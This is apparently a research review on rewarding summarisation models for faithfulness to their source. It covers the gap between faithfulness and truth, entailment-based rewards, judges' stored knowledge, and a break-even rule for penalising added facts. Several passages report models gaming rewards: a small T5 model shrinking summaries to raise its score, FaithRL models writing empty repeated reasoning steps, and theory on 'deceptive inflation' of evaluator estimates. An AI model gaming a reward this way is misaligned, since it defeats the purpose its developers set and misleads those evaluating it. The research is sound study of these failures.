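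A trusting evaluator believes that 75% of added titles are correct and so scores every title at 0.5. The summariser then scores highest by adding a title every time. Its average score rises from 0.25 to 0.5, while the true value of its summaries falls from 0.5 to 0. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the score rises and the evaluator overestimates the model by a larger amount. Their term does not imply intent to deceive.

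A sceptical evaluator believes that only 25% of added titles are correct and scores every title at −0.5, so the summariser earns most by never adding one. It avoids wrong guesses but also drops the titles it knew, and the true value again falls to 0. This meets the definition of overjustification, in which a model gives up real value and the evaluator underestimates its value less than before. Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur if the truly best model does not earn the evaluator's top score. The proof assumes that each state always produces the same observation, as it does here.

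Some evidence supports the trusting case. For answers that are simply right or wrong, *When Your AIs Deceive You* predicts that if training leaves the share of right answers unchanged, evaluators will accept more of the wrong answers, reject fewer of the right ones, or both. The post cites an experiment in which evaluators accepted more wrong answers after training, but it did not show that they rejected fewer right ones.

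A support reward has the same effect as the sceptical evaluator, but for a different reason. The evaluator in the theory cares about the truth but estimates it badly, whereas a support scorer does not estimate it at all and would give an added title a low score even if 99% of added titles were correct. The theory also assumes that the hidden part of the state matters. For a developer who wants only faithfulness, the article and the summary are the whole state, so a support reward uses all the relevant information. The limit affects developers who want summaries to be true, or who want to keep true background information.

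Lang and colleagues mention one case, which they call unrealistic, in which partial observation does no harm. If the evaluator knew exactly how the model behaves and reasoned perfectly about the world, the average score would be correct even without any observations. For example, an evaluator who knew that half of the summariser's titles were wrong would give them an average score of 0. This is another form of the assumption about truth rates. It allows a fair comparison between whole models, but the evaluator would have to learn the new rate each time training changed the model.

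Their own proposal is to work out the evaluator's beliefs and use them to interpret the scores. This does not always recover what the evaluator wants. From the trusting evaluator's score of 0.5, a developer who knew about the 75% belief could infer only that

0.75 · G(true) + 0.25 · G(false) = 0.5

The values 1 and −1 satisfy this equation, but so do 0 and 2, which would mean that the evaluator prefers false titles. Lang and colleagues call what the equation leaves undetermined the ambiguity, and describe exactly when it disappears. In four small simulated tests, standard training failed every time, while taking the evaluator's beliefs into account led to the best behaviour in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck.

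In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) replace beliefs about whole sequences of events with beliefs about features, such as whether a proof is correct. They show that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs across all observations cover every combination of features that can occur. Articles that state a person's office could help in this way, because an evaluator can check a title against them, and the scores would then reveal a preference for true titles.

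For summaries, however, it was already clear that the developer prefers correct job titles. In Lang and Forré's method, the value of a behaviour depends on the features it really has, so someone or something must still determine whether Juncker led the Commission or the Council. The extracts do not contain the answer, so understanding the evaluator well does not help the developer find it.

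## What summarisers learn from an entailment reward

If an entailment classifier scores a true and a false addition equally, the calculated optimum makes both rarer by the same factor. Roit and colleagues tested how this kind of reward changes summaries in practice. They used T5 models, which are now old, but they had people read the summaries and they traced individual changes in wording, whereas the later studies described here rely mainly on automatic judges.

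### Results on XSum

In the main experiment, Roit and colleagues applied the reward to the largest T5 model, which has 11 billion parameters, with α set to 0.1 (the weaker anchor penalty) and 0.2 (the stronger). As a simpler use of the same classifier, they removed every training pair whose reference summary it did not label as entailed, then trained a model without reinforcement learning on the remaining 60% of XSum's training set.

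The classifier then scored each model's summaries of the test articles. For 100 articles, three raters from a pool of eleven also judged each summary. They answered yes or no to whether it was understandable, was fully supported by the article, captured a main idea of the article, and was concise. Almost every summary was understandable. The table gives the other results, along with summary length, counted in words and punctuation marks.

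| Summaries | Entailed (classifier) | Supported by the article (raters) | Captures a main idea (raters) | Concise (raters) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor model | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% | 21.7 |
| Model trained on filtered pairs | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% | 20.7 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% | 17.7 |
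| BBC journalists' opening sentences | Not reported | 23.6% | 62.6% | 30.3% | Not reported |

The raters' percentages have a margin of error of about five points either way. The classifier also supplied the reward, so its column partly measures how well the model learned to score highly on that classifier. But raters also judged summaries fully supported about twice as often, in 56.6% of ratings, up from 27.3%. A separate metric based on question answering, which was not used in training, rose from 41.1 to 54.8. The reward therefore made summaries more faithful. Using the same classifier to filter the training data helped much less, and the resulting four-point gain in the raters' column is within the margin of error.

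The gain was smaller on other datasets than on XSum. On TL;DR, the classifier already accepted 94.1% of the anchor model's summaries, and training raised this to 99.4%. When Roit and colleagues used the TL;DR models to summarise CNN/DailyMail articles, the figure rose from 92.5% to 95.0%. The XSum anchor model had learned from its training data to add material that the articles lacked, so there was much more for training with the reward to remove.

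### What the raters could judge

Like the scorer, the raters had to judge each summary by the article alone. A summary passed if it would be correct with "According to the news article" in front of it. Raters had to answer "no" if a key detail was missing from the article or the article contradicted it, so a rater who followed the instructions would reject both "European Commission President" and "European Council President" in the Juncker summary. The raters' answers therefore cannot show whether the summaries became more accurate about the world.

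Raters judged the BBC journalist's opening sentence fully supported in only 23.6% of ratings, the lowest figure in the comparison. This is probably because Narayan and colleagues built XSum by removing that sentence, which introduced the people and events, from each article. If the question had measured truth, the figure would suggest errors in about three-quarters of the BBC's opening sentences, which is less likely.

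The conciseness question may also have favoured summaries without background. Raters had to reject a summary if it included details not central to the article, and a correct job title could count as such a detail. The large gain in conciseness may therefore come partly from the model no longer adding some true information.

The classifier's pass rate was 37 percentage points higher than the raters' for the anchor model and 38 points higher for the model trained with α at 0.1. The comparison is rough, because the classifier scored the full test set and the raters saw 100 articles. All three raters agreed on support in only 60% of cases, and they had instructions to answer "no" for any slight deviation. Still, the gap was nearly the same for both models, which suggests that training removed unsupported content that the classifier could detect and left much of what it could not. Roit and colleagues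 acknowledge that training cannot correct an error that the reward does not register.

### Sixty changes of verdict

To find out which changes in wording raised the scores, Roit and colleagues took 200 articles from XSum's validation set and saved the model's summaries of them every 4,000 training steps. They used the version with α at 0.2, whose summaries usually kept the same main clause and main people from one checkpoint to the next. They selected 60 cases in which the classifier's label changed between two consecutive checkpoints. Most summaries changed label only once, from "not entailed" to "entailed".

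In the largest group, with 27 cases, the summary left out a detail such as a time, a place or a reason. An early summary reported that police had arrested two people "on suspicion of manslaughter" after a boy died at a water park. The later version mentioned the arrests and the death but not the suspected offence. It also changed the boy's age from three to four, and the classifier accepted it.

In 13 cases the model replaced a detail with something more general. In one summary, it first wrote that two astronauts had landed in Florida after a year on the International Space Station, and later wrote that they had returned to Earth. The general version is safer because it is true wherever they landed.

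In another 16 cases, the model changed the claim itself. In one, it first wrote that a Nigerian official had declared that the Islamist group Boko Haram was no longer a threat, and at the next checkpoint that the official had denied the group was behind an attack on a mosque. In 8 cases the model replaced one participant with another. In the example that Roit and colleagues print, a football manager apologised for swearing on live television together with a striker. The next version replaced the striker with a different team-mate, and the summary went from "entailed" to "not entailed". A few changes fitted none of these groups. The counts add up to more than 60 because some summaries changed in more than one way.

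Leaving out a detail or making it more general gives a summary fewer things to get wrong, but it also removes correct information if the detail was true. Roit and colleagues do not report whether the lost details were true, so the 60 cases show how the model's summaries became better supported but not how much true information they lost. Measuring that loss would require checking each missing detail against another source, for example to find out whether the astronauts did land in Florida.

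Overlap with the journalists' sentences is only weak evidence of what the model learned. The ROUGE-1 score, which measures this overlap, fell from 45.3 to 41.8 with the weaker anchor penalty and to 44.8 with the stronger one. A model that stops adding titles and years absent from the article will share fewer words with references that contain them, but rephrasing and shortening also lower the score. The model was not simply copying, since the average length of the passages it took word for word from the article rose only from 0.79 to 0.98 on the study's measure, while the share of its words that also occur in the article rose from 68.9% to 75.0%.

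### Short summaries and empty steps

A support reward usually favours saying less. If each detail in a summary has a 90% chance of being supported, independently of the others, a summary with six details is fully supported 53% of the time, and one with three details 73% of the time. A model can therefore raise its score by including fewer details, without getting better at reading the article.

The smallest model in the study, with 220 million parameters, did this to an extreme. With the settings that worked for the larger models, its summaries shrank to half the length of the references while its entailment score rose. Roit and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose. They suggest two reasons why summaries from the models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters stayed close to their original length. A larger model may be better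 able to satisfy both the reward and the anchor penalty. Its anchor model is also larger and may assign lower probability to summaries that leave out too much, which makes the penalty more effective.

The 11-billion-parameter model with α at 0.1 used 18% fewer words and punctuation marks than the anchor model, yet more of its summaries captured a main idea. It may have replaced unsupported details with more relevant material, or removing those details may simply have left fewer distractions from the main point.

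More recent training has produced a similar trade-off. Ye and colleagues' method keeps only the preferences on which two source-grounded metrics agree. They measured its effect with AlignScore, a third metric that compares the summary with the article. On XSum, the score rose from 61.9 to 86.6 for BART, but only from 86.1 to 88.7 for a LLaMA model with 3 billion parameters. They had not trained the LLaMA model on XSum's references, which may explain why it started so much higher and had less to correct.

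Ye and colleagues then used GPT-4o mini, a version of ChatGPT, to compare the overall quality of summaries from before and after the training, for 500 articles or posts from each dataset. It chose the newer summaries in 51.4% of comparisons for BART on XSum, but in only 39.0% to 47.2% for the other models on XSum and for all models on TL;DR. When they prompted it to explain its choices, they found that the summaries it chose contained more detail, while the newly trained models had left out details, which reduced the risk of inconsistency.

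This seems to conflict with the human raters, who judged the shorter T5 summaries better at capturing main ideas. But the raters answered separate questions about each summary, while ChatGPT chose an overall winner on criteria that included how informative the summary was. Automatic judges also tend to rate longer text higher, so some of their preference may not reflect quality. Neither test established whether the lost details were true.

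The gain on XSum was smallest for a DeepSeek model that writes out its reasoning before the summary. Ye and colleagues suspect this is because their metrics score only the final summary and miss errors in the reasoning. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applies a support reward to the reasoning itself. Its method, FaithRL, trains small models to answer questions about a given text, not to summarise it.

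FaithRL divides the reasoning into sentences, and a detector called HHEM-2.1 checks each one against the text. If the final answer is correct, each sentence earns 1 when the text supports it and −1 when it does not. If the final answer is wrong, every sentence receives −1. The reward therefore depends partly on a known correct answer, although the detector's check uses only the text.

With a reward for each sentence, the models gamed the reward by writing steps that the text supported but that added nothing to the reasoning, such as restatements of what they had already written. This differs from writing a short summary, which reduces risk by omitting claims.

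Nie and colleagues responded by penalising a lack of new information. For each sentence, another model finds the most similar earlier sentence. If the similarity is above 0.9 and the detector has accepted the new sentence, the reward falls by 0.2 for the first such repetition, 0.4 for the second and so on, until it reaches zero. They also penalised repeated sequences of words.

The penalty for repeated word sequences mattered more than the penalty for lack of new information, at least for a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. With the full method, the text supported the model's answers 79.8% of the time, and the accuracy score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 62.3. Without the penalty for lack of new information, the figures were 77.9% and 61.1. Without the penalty for repeated word sequences, they were 74.1% and 54.7.

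Summaries that say little are easier to guard against than false ones. A program can detect repetition by comparing sentences with each other, and excessive brevity by counting words. A source-grounded scorer already has the information it needs for both checks, but it cannot establish who led the Commission by comparing the summary with an article that doesn't name the leader.

FaithRL also reduced unsupported reasoning. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered questions about news articles correctly, a separate judge model found 21.0% of its reasoning sentences unsupported before training and 7.5% afterwards. Rewarding only correct answers made unsupported reasoning more common, even though the final answers became more faithful. A model can reach a correct answer using knowledge that is not in the text, and a reward for the answer also reinforces the reasoning steps that relied on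 that knowledge.

These results depend on how well automatic scorers recognise when a source supports a claim. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* reports that HHEM-2.1 performed better overall than an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. But *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) finds that both specialised detectors (HHEM is one) and language-model judges still struggle to identify hallucinations accurately.

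### Additions that the classifier accepted

Roit and colleagues examined what their own classifier missed. In 39 of the 100 summaries from the model with α at 0.1, a majority of raters found something that the article did not support, and the raters marked the words responsible. In 28 of the 39, these were small additions, mostly names, numbers, places and job titles that did not appear in the article. The classifier had accepted most of these 28 summaries. Five others contradicted the article and five contained larger hallucinations. The paper does not describe the remaining one.

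One article mentioned a man named Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him the "Irish Ambassador". Roit and colleagues treat this as a true addition. But O'Malley was the United States ambassador to Ireland from 2014 to 2017, and he had given up his Irish citizenship to take the post. Most readers would take "Irish Ambassador" to mean, falsely, that he represented Ireland.

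Roit and colleagues suspect that the classifier accepted such additions because the knowledge it had stored in earlier training conflicted with the article. If O'Malley's name had often appeared near the words "ambassador" and "Ireland" in that training data, the classifier might give the title a high entailment probability even though the article does not contain it.

This would be an exception to the two-worlds argument, because facts about the world could affect the reward through the classifier's stored knowledge. Even a small effect could matter, since the calculated optimum magnifies small differences in entailment probability. If the classifier had stored a wrong fact, the reward would favour a false title just as strongly. The summariser would then learn whatever associations the classifier had stored, including half-right ones like O'Malley's title.

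A simpler explanation for the accepted additions is that the classifier may miss one unsupported word in a sentence that the article otherwise supports, whether or not the word is true. The change in the boy's age from three to four, which was still judged "entailed", might be such an error. Training would make these cases more prominent, because it removes the additions that the classifier detects and leaves those it misses.

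If the classifier accepts additions because of its stored knowledge, it should accept true ones more often than comparable false ones. If it fails to detect small additions, it should accept both at about the same rate. Roit and colleagues did not sort the 28 summaries by whether the additions were true, so their analysis does not show which explanation is correct.

### Tests of stored knowledge in judges

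Later experiments have tested directly whether a judge uses its own knowledge when it should use only the text it is given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave language-model judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked them whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. In half of the tests, they replaced the reference answer with a wrong one.

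In one example, the question is about a goalkeeper and the original reference answer is Gianluigi Buffon. A plausible replacement is Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, and a random replacement is Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. For each version of the reference, the judge was given one candidate answer that agreed with it and one that did not. If the reference named Lehmann, the judge should accept "Lehmann" and reject "Buffon", whatever it had learned about football.

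Lee and colleagues tested thirteen judges on four sets of questions. Accuracy generally fell most on SciQ, a set of science questions. The table shows the accuracy of five of the judges on SciQ before and after the replacement.

| Judge | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
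| Qwen-3-30B, with reasoning | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

A judge that rejected every answer would score 50% in this test, because half of the candidates do not agree with the reference. A judge that ignored the reference and relied only on correct knowledge would score zero after the replacement. Llama scored 36.2%, less than it would have scored by rejecting every answer.

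Several further results suggest that stored knowledge is the cause. When Lee and colleagues used a judge's own mistaken answer as the replacement reference, accuracy hardly changed, so the judge could follow the procedure when the reference didn't conflict with its stored knowledge. Accuracy dropped more when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. It dropped less for questions whose answers change quickly, where a model's stored answers are likely to be less fixed.

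Better instructions helped only partly. With random replacements on SciQ, GPT-4o's accuracy normally fell by 48.7 points, but it fell by 34.1 points when the prompt gave more direct instructions. Asking the model to reason step by step increased the fall to 66.2 points, although this reduced the fall when the replacement was plausible. Lee and colleagues found that written reasoning tends to make the model rely more on its own beliefs when the conflict is large.

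Larger models were not reliably better either, but results differed greatly between models. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any of the four sets of questions, and the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B did much better than the ordinary version. Language-model judges therefore do not inevitably rely heavily on stored knowledge.

The experiment also differs from the O'Malley case. Lee and colleagues tested question answering and note that their results may not carry over to summarisation. In their test the reference contradicts the judge's prior knowledge, while the article about O'Malley does not mention his job. The judges' most common mistake was to reject answers that matched the replaced reference, whereas Roit and colleagues suspect that a scorer accepts an unsupported claim because it matches the scorer's prior knowledge. A closer test would give judges articles that leave out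 a person's job, and compare how often they accept a true claim about that job and a false one.

Specialised detectors seem to do better than many general-purpose judges. *RAGognizer* (2026) trains a language model together with a component that detects hallucinations relative to a given text. It measures detection by AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen faithful one, so guessing would score 50%. When the text contradicted the model's stored knowledge, *RAGognizer* scored 93.8%, close to the score of MiniCheck-7B, a model built to check facts against a text.

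The same detector scored 69.3% when it received no text. With nothing to compare the response against, it must have used either stored knowledge or other signs of unreliability, such as the model's uncertainty. A detector can therefore follow a text well when given one and still have some ability to tell true from false without one. The test does not show whether that ability affects its verdict when a text is present but does not mention the claim.

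Developers still rely on instructions to stop judges from using outside knowledge. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) uses a judge to check facts a model extracted from a Wikipedia document. Under its prompt, the judge must draw inferences from the document alone and label a fact as hallucinated if only outside knowledge supports it. The results for GPT-4o suggest that some judges will not apply such a rule consistently, especially to well-known facts.

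A judge's stored knowledge can also enter the training data. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) collected 111,897 summaries of news articles and conversations, written by four language models. They asked GPT-4o to mark any words inconsistent with the source. On XSum articles, it marked words in 70% of the summaries by the smallest model (1 billion parameters) and 25% of those by the largest (8 billion).

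Huang and colleagues then trained models on these labels in three ways. The most effective, called unlikelihood training, adds a loss of −log(1 − p) for each marked token, where p is the probability that the model gives it. The loss is 0.11 when p is 0.1 and 2.30 when p is 0.9, so the penalty is largest for the marked tokens that the model is most likely to write. This method can lower the probability of the words "European Commission President" without penalising the rest of the sentence, whereas a single entailment score lowers the probability of the whole summary.

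What the summariser learns about the two Juncker titles then depends on which of them GPT-4o marks. If it marks both, training makes both less likely. If it recognises the true title and marks only the false one, the summariser learns to prefer the true title, even though the developers asked only for consistency with the source. Huang and colleagues measured the results with three metrics that compare the summary with its source, one of which also uses GPT-4o. All three training methods improved faithfulness, but these metrics cannot measure how much of GPT-4o's own knowledge passed into the summarisers.

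A judge that keeps strictly to the article would remove this influence. Replacing GPT-4o with a judge that follows the text as closely as GPT-5 did in Lee and colleagues' tests could therefore make a summariser more faithful, but could also remove the accidental advantage that true additions have over false ones.

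## How often added facts are true, and whether to penalise them all

A summariser that stops adding facts loses the true ones along with the false ones, so how much it loses depends on how often its additions were true. Two studies of XSum summaries seem to disagree about this. Maynez and colleagues report that over 90% of the models' extrinsic hallucinations were wrong, while Cao and colleagues found that slightly more than half of the added names, places, dates and numbers were right.

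### Two counts of true additions

Maynez and colleagues compared the journalists' sentences for 500 XSum articles with summaries by four models. Three of the models (PTGEN, TCONVS2S and TRANS2S) had learned only from XSum. The fourth, BERTS2S, started from BERT, a language model already trained extensively on general text.

Counting intrinsic as well as extrinsic hallucinations, 76.9% of the journalists' sentences contained at least one. The models' figures ranged from 73.1% to 79.3%.

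Three annotators then judged whether each hallucinated summary was true, using the article, Wikipedia and Google Search. A summary counted as true only if all three found evidence for everything in it. They did not check the journalists' sentences.

| Model | Summaries with an extrinsic hallucination | Summaries with one that were judged true | Share judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTGEN | 63.3% | 2.2% | 3.5% |
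| TCONVS2S | 71.5% | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| TRANS2S | 68.1% | 3.4% | 5.0% |
| BERTS2S | 64.1% | 6.6% | 10.3% |

The first two columns of figures are percentages of all 500 summaries, and the last column is the second divided by the first. For the four models together, 6.4% of the summaries with an extrinsic hallucination were true, which agrees with the "over 90%" figure. For BERTS2S alone, just under 90% were wrong.

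Cao and colleagues judged single entities instead of whole summaries. They extracted 2,838 entities from 800 BART-generated summaries, and two of the paper's authors and three graduate students labelled them. If the article did not support an entity, the annotator searched for it online. BART had correctly added to one summary that the events took place in Cardiff, but in another it had given a café the wrong name, "Waverley".

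The article supported 1,921 of the entities. Another 441 were true additions and 421 were false ones, so 51% of the additions were true. The remaining 55 were intrinsic hallucinations, which Cao and colleagues left out of their experiments.

### Why the counts differ

One reason is that the two methods count different units. The summary that mentions "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin" and the "2016 London mayoral election" is false under the first method, but under the second it contains one true addition and one false one.

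If each addition has a 51% chance of being true, independently of the others, a summary with two additions has a 26% chance of being entirely true, and one with three has a 13% chance. But BART's summaries averaged only about one added entity each (862 in 800 summaries). Even if many summaries had none and others had two, this compounding is unlikely to explain the whole drop from 51% to about 10%.

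The first study also counted more kinds of error. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, analysed the same annotations and found that names and quantities accounted for 57% of the hallucinated summaries from BERTS2S. The rest had other errors, such as invented events, which a count of entities misses. A summary with a true addition also failed if it contradicted the article elsewhere. Some of the older models' output was hardly meaningful, such as a TCONVS2S summary reporting that a coal mine had collapsed because of the loss of a coal mine.

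The models differed as well. BERTS2S, the only one of the four with general training, had the highest share of true additions, and BART is a later, larger model with more of that training. No one has applied both counting methods to the same summaries, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the methods.

Both studies treated a claim as untrue if the annotators could find no evidence for it. This rule lowers both figures, so it does not explain the gap between them. The real shares may be somewhat higher, since a correct detail from a local news story may not appear anywhere online.

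### Entailment follows the article more closely than the truth

Maynez and colleagues also compared automatic scores with their annotators' judgements. They trained an entailment classifier on a general dataset of sentence pairs and applied it to the articles and summaries. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the judgements of faithfulness, but only 0.26 with those of factuality. Even a scorer without any knowledge of the world should show some correlation with factuality, because a faithful summary of a correct article is also true.

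They then used the classifier to choose, from the four models' summaries of each article, the one with the highest entailment probability. The table compares the chosen summaries with those of BERTS2S, the best single model.

| | BERTS2S | Chosen by entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 26.9% | 31.5% |
| Unfaithful but true | 7.8% | 7.1% |
| Faithful or true, in total | 34.7% | 38.6% |
| Share of unfaithful summaries that were true | 10.7% | 10.4% |

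Choosing summaries by entailment made more of them faithful, and therefore more of them true overall. But among the summaries that still contained a hallucination, the share that were true hardly changed. The earlier calculation predicts this pattern for a scorer that cannot distinguish true additions from false ones. The confirmation is weak, because the fall from 7.8% to 7.1% is only three or four summaries, and the method also replaced some BERTS2S summaries with ones from less accurate models.

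A simple test by Cao and colleagues shows the same difference for single entities. Their rule labelled an entity as both hallucinated and false if it did not occur in the article. The rule was right about hallucination 92.9% of the time and about truth 81.3% of the time. Calling every entity true would have been right for about 85% of the entities in the full dataset, because most entities came from the article and half of the additions were correct. Checking entities against the article was therefore a good test of faithfulness, but probably no better at judging truth than assuming that every entity was true.

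### The case for strict faithfulness

Someone who asks for a summary of a BBC article wants to know what that article reports. The summary presents all its claims as the article's content, so an added claim misinforms the reader about the article even if it is true. For example, a reader who relied on the summary to quote the BBC on Juncker's office would be quoting something the article text does not contain.

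Readers can check a supported claim in the article, but they have to look elsewhere to check an added one, and they can't tell from the summary's wording which claims were added. According to Ji and colleagues, most of the literature treats extrinsic hallucinations with caution because they cannot be verified from the source, and tolerance for them in summarisation is very low.

*RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of 17,790 responses by six language models to texts they were given, counts additions as hallucinations even when they may be true, such as the name of a local officer whom the text leaves unnamed. The paper's reason is that language models often get such details wrong, partly because their stored knowledge goes out of date. For example, Juncker left office in 2019, so a model that learned his title from older news could wrongly give it to him in a summary of a later article. Additions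 that may be true also carry an extra label in the collection, for developers with other needs.

### The case for allowing true additions

Maynez and colleagues argue that people naturally use what they know when they summarise a text. A good sports report reflects an understanding of the game, and a summary for a particular audience should reflect what that audience needs. They accept hallucinations that make a summary better, as long as the summary stays true to the article and the relevant background knowledge.

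The Juncker example supports this view. A reader who does not follow European politics may not know why a plan from "Mr Juncker" matters, and his title explains it. Cao and colleagues use the example to argue that some true additions are important for understanding a summary. The journalist's opening sentence probably contained the title too. Writers of science summaries for the public also routinely add background, as *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* notes. A rule against all additions would therefore reject much of what professional writers do.

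Neither side defends false additions. The strict side's main practical objection to allowing true ones is that readers cannot tell which are true. If the developer could check every addition, most of the disagreement would disappear, although a true addition would still misrepresent what the article contains. Cao and colleagues attempt such a check with a classifier trained to predict which additions are true. A developer with only a source-grounded reward must either penalise all additions or leave them all alone.

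### A break-even rule

That choice depends on how often additions are true and on how much harm the false ones do. Let p be the probability that an addition is true, G the benefit to the reader of a true addition, and C the cost of a false one. If leaving the addition out has a value of 0, an average addition is worth

p · G − (1 − p) · C

A blanket penalty is better than no penalty when this value is negative, that is, when

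C / G > p / (1 − p)

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio. If the ratio of a false addition's harm to a true one's benefit is higher than this, the developer should penalise all additions.

| Probability that an addition is true | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|
| 10% (close to the whole-summary figure for BERTS2S) | 0.11 |
| 51% (the entity counts for BART) | 1.05 |
| 80% (invented) | 4 |
| 95% (invented) | 19 |

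If 10% of added facts are true, penalising them all is right even if a false addition does an eighth as much harm as a true one does good. For the entities BART adds, a blanket penalty is right if a false addition does slightly more harm than a true one does good. This is probably true for most news, because a reader who believes that Juncker led the European Council is worse off than one who has never learned his title. If 95% of added facts are true, a blanket penalty is a mistake unless a false addition does more than 19 times as much harm as a true one does good.

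Which of the two measured rates is more relevant depends partly on the reward. The rate for whole summaries is more relevant to a single entailment score, and the rate for entities is more relevant to a penalty on individual words.

The rule also applies to each type of addition separately. In an earlier invented example, 80% of added job titles and 30% of added numbers were correct, which gives break-even ratios of 4 and 0.43. A developer who thinks a false addition does twice as much harm as a true one does good should penalise added numbers but not added titles.

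The rule treats G as fixed, but G may fall as errors become more common. A reader who knows that half of all added titles are wrong cannot rely on any of them without checking, so even the true ones are less useful. This strengthens the case for a penalty when p is low.

The rule also assumes that removing an addition leaves nothing false behind. An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how this can fail. Their program looked in BART's summaries for names and quantities that were not in the article, and created alternative versions by replacing them with others of the same type from the article. A classifier then chose the best version, which could be the original. Two experts judged 95 of the summaries that the program had changed.

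| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 23.8% | 59.5% |
| Extrinsic hallucination | 71.7% | 9.2% |
| Intrinsic hallucination | 1.7% | 29.1% |

Most additions disappeared, but many summaries now misused something from the article. One of BART's summaries correctly said that Helmut Kohl, the former German chancellor, had died at the age of 87. The article did not give his age, and the program changed it to 39, a number the article used for something else. A reward based only on entity matching would accept this error because "39" occurs in the article.

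If removing an addition leaves a false claim with the same harm C in a share r of cases, the break-even ratio becomes p / (1 − p − r). With BART's entity counts and r at 0.3, roughly the rate in this experiment, the ratio rises from 1.05 to about 2.7. An entailment reward should do less damage than this program because it also penalises claims that contradict the article, at least those the classifier detects.

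### Legal, clinical and lay summaries

The harm from a false addition and the benefit from a true one vary with the reader and the task, so the same truth rate can justify a penalty in one setting and not in another. Additions are worth allowing only if the truth rate p is greater than C / (C + G). If a false addition to a legal summary does 50 times as much harm as a true one does good, more than 98% of additions would have to be true. In a casual summary of a film review, where a false addition might do half as much harm as a true one does good, the truth rate would only have to be more than a third.

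Lawyers usually need to know what a particular document says. An added date or exception could change the advice they give, and they can look up any background themselves. Clinicians reading a patient's record also know the background. Explaining what a common drug is for helps them little, while an invented dose or allergy could injure the patient. Ji and colleagues use a summary of a patient information form to show how hallucination can be dangerous.

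Additions are more useful in a summary of a research paper for the general public, because the paper assumes knowledge that the reader lacks. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* forbids its models to add outside information to summaries of EU legal texts, but asks them for short definitions of technical terms in lay summaries of science. Ji and colleagues find still more tolerance for additions in open-ended conversation, because a chatbot also has to keep the user interested.

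Patients reading summaries of medical research need more explanation than doctors do, but they are less able to recognise a mistake and may act on it. *Faithful by Design* (2026) evaluates summaries of clinical trials by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for three kinds of audience. Of the six aspects of quality it scores, the summaries did worst on unsupported claims, with a mean of 1.55, compared with 2.29 for factual accuracy. Summaries for patients tended to do slightly worse on unsupported claims than those for the other audiences. The unsupported-claims score measures whether claims can be traced to the trial record, so a correct explanation of a medical term could lower it as much as an invented side effect.

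A developer might therefore allow added definitions in a patient summary but penalise added results or doses. Definitions are more often right, because they are the same across many of the model's training texts, and they are also what the patient most needs.

### Newer models

To apply the rule, a developer needs to know how often the facts added by their summariser are true. The XSum studies tested models that are now several generations old, and the evidence on newer models is mostly indirect.

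*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) had 11 annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, examine summaries by ten language models of the time. The annotators called a hallucination "benign" if world knowledge, common sense or reasoning supported it and a reader would accept or welcome it. They called it "unwanted" if it contradicted the passage or added something with no basis in fact, and "questionable" if people might disagree about whether it was a hallucination. Each summary received the worst label given to any part of it.

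Of the summaries in which annotators marked anything, 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's contained only benign hallucinations, compared with 20% of GPT-4o's and 6% of those from Phi-3-mini, a small model. The closest figure in the older study is for BERTS2S, where 10.7% of unfaithful summaries were true. The comparison is loose because Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed, and their annotators often disagreed about what was benign. It suggests that additions by the stronger 2024 models were more often acceptable than those by BERTS2S, but that most of the stronger models' flagged summaries still contained something worse.

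*HALoGEN* (2025) includes a small study of OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Of 50 hallucinations in its summaries, 46% were extrinsic, and most of these contained a specific fact that could be looked up. For each such fact, the researchers searched ten relevant documents from the model's training data and found no evidence for it. The model may have invented these facts, although ten documents are a tiny part of that data.

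*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) labels summary sentences "Out-Dependent" if outside knowledge is needed to support them and "Fabricated" if neither the document nor outside knowledge supports them. Dividing the number of Out-Dependent sentences by the total in both groups would give a truth rate for sentences that go beyond the document. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* tests models from 2026 but does not report a separate truth rate for their additions.

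Newer models have learned from more text, so they are probably right more often about well-known people such as Juncker. They may be no more reliable about a local officer or a café, which few texts mention. A single figure for how often added facts are true would hide this difference, and a developer who summarises local news cannot safely rely on a figure measured on international news.

A developer can estimate how often additions are true by checking a sample by hand. If 80 out of 100 are true, the real rate is probably between about 71% and 87%, which puts the break-even ratio of harm from a false addition to benefit from a true one between roughly 2.5 and 6.5. That is precise enough for a legal summary, where the actual ratio is far higher. If a false addition does about four times as much harm as a true one does good, the developer would have to check several hundred more additions,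 and might still find the two options almost equally good.

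## When the article is wrong, outdated or incomplete

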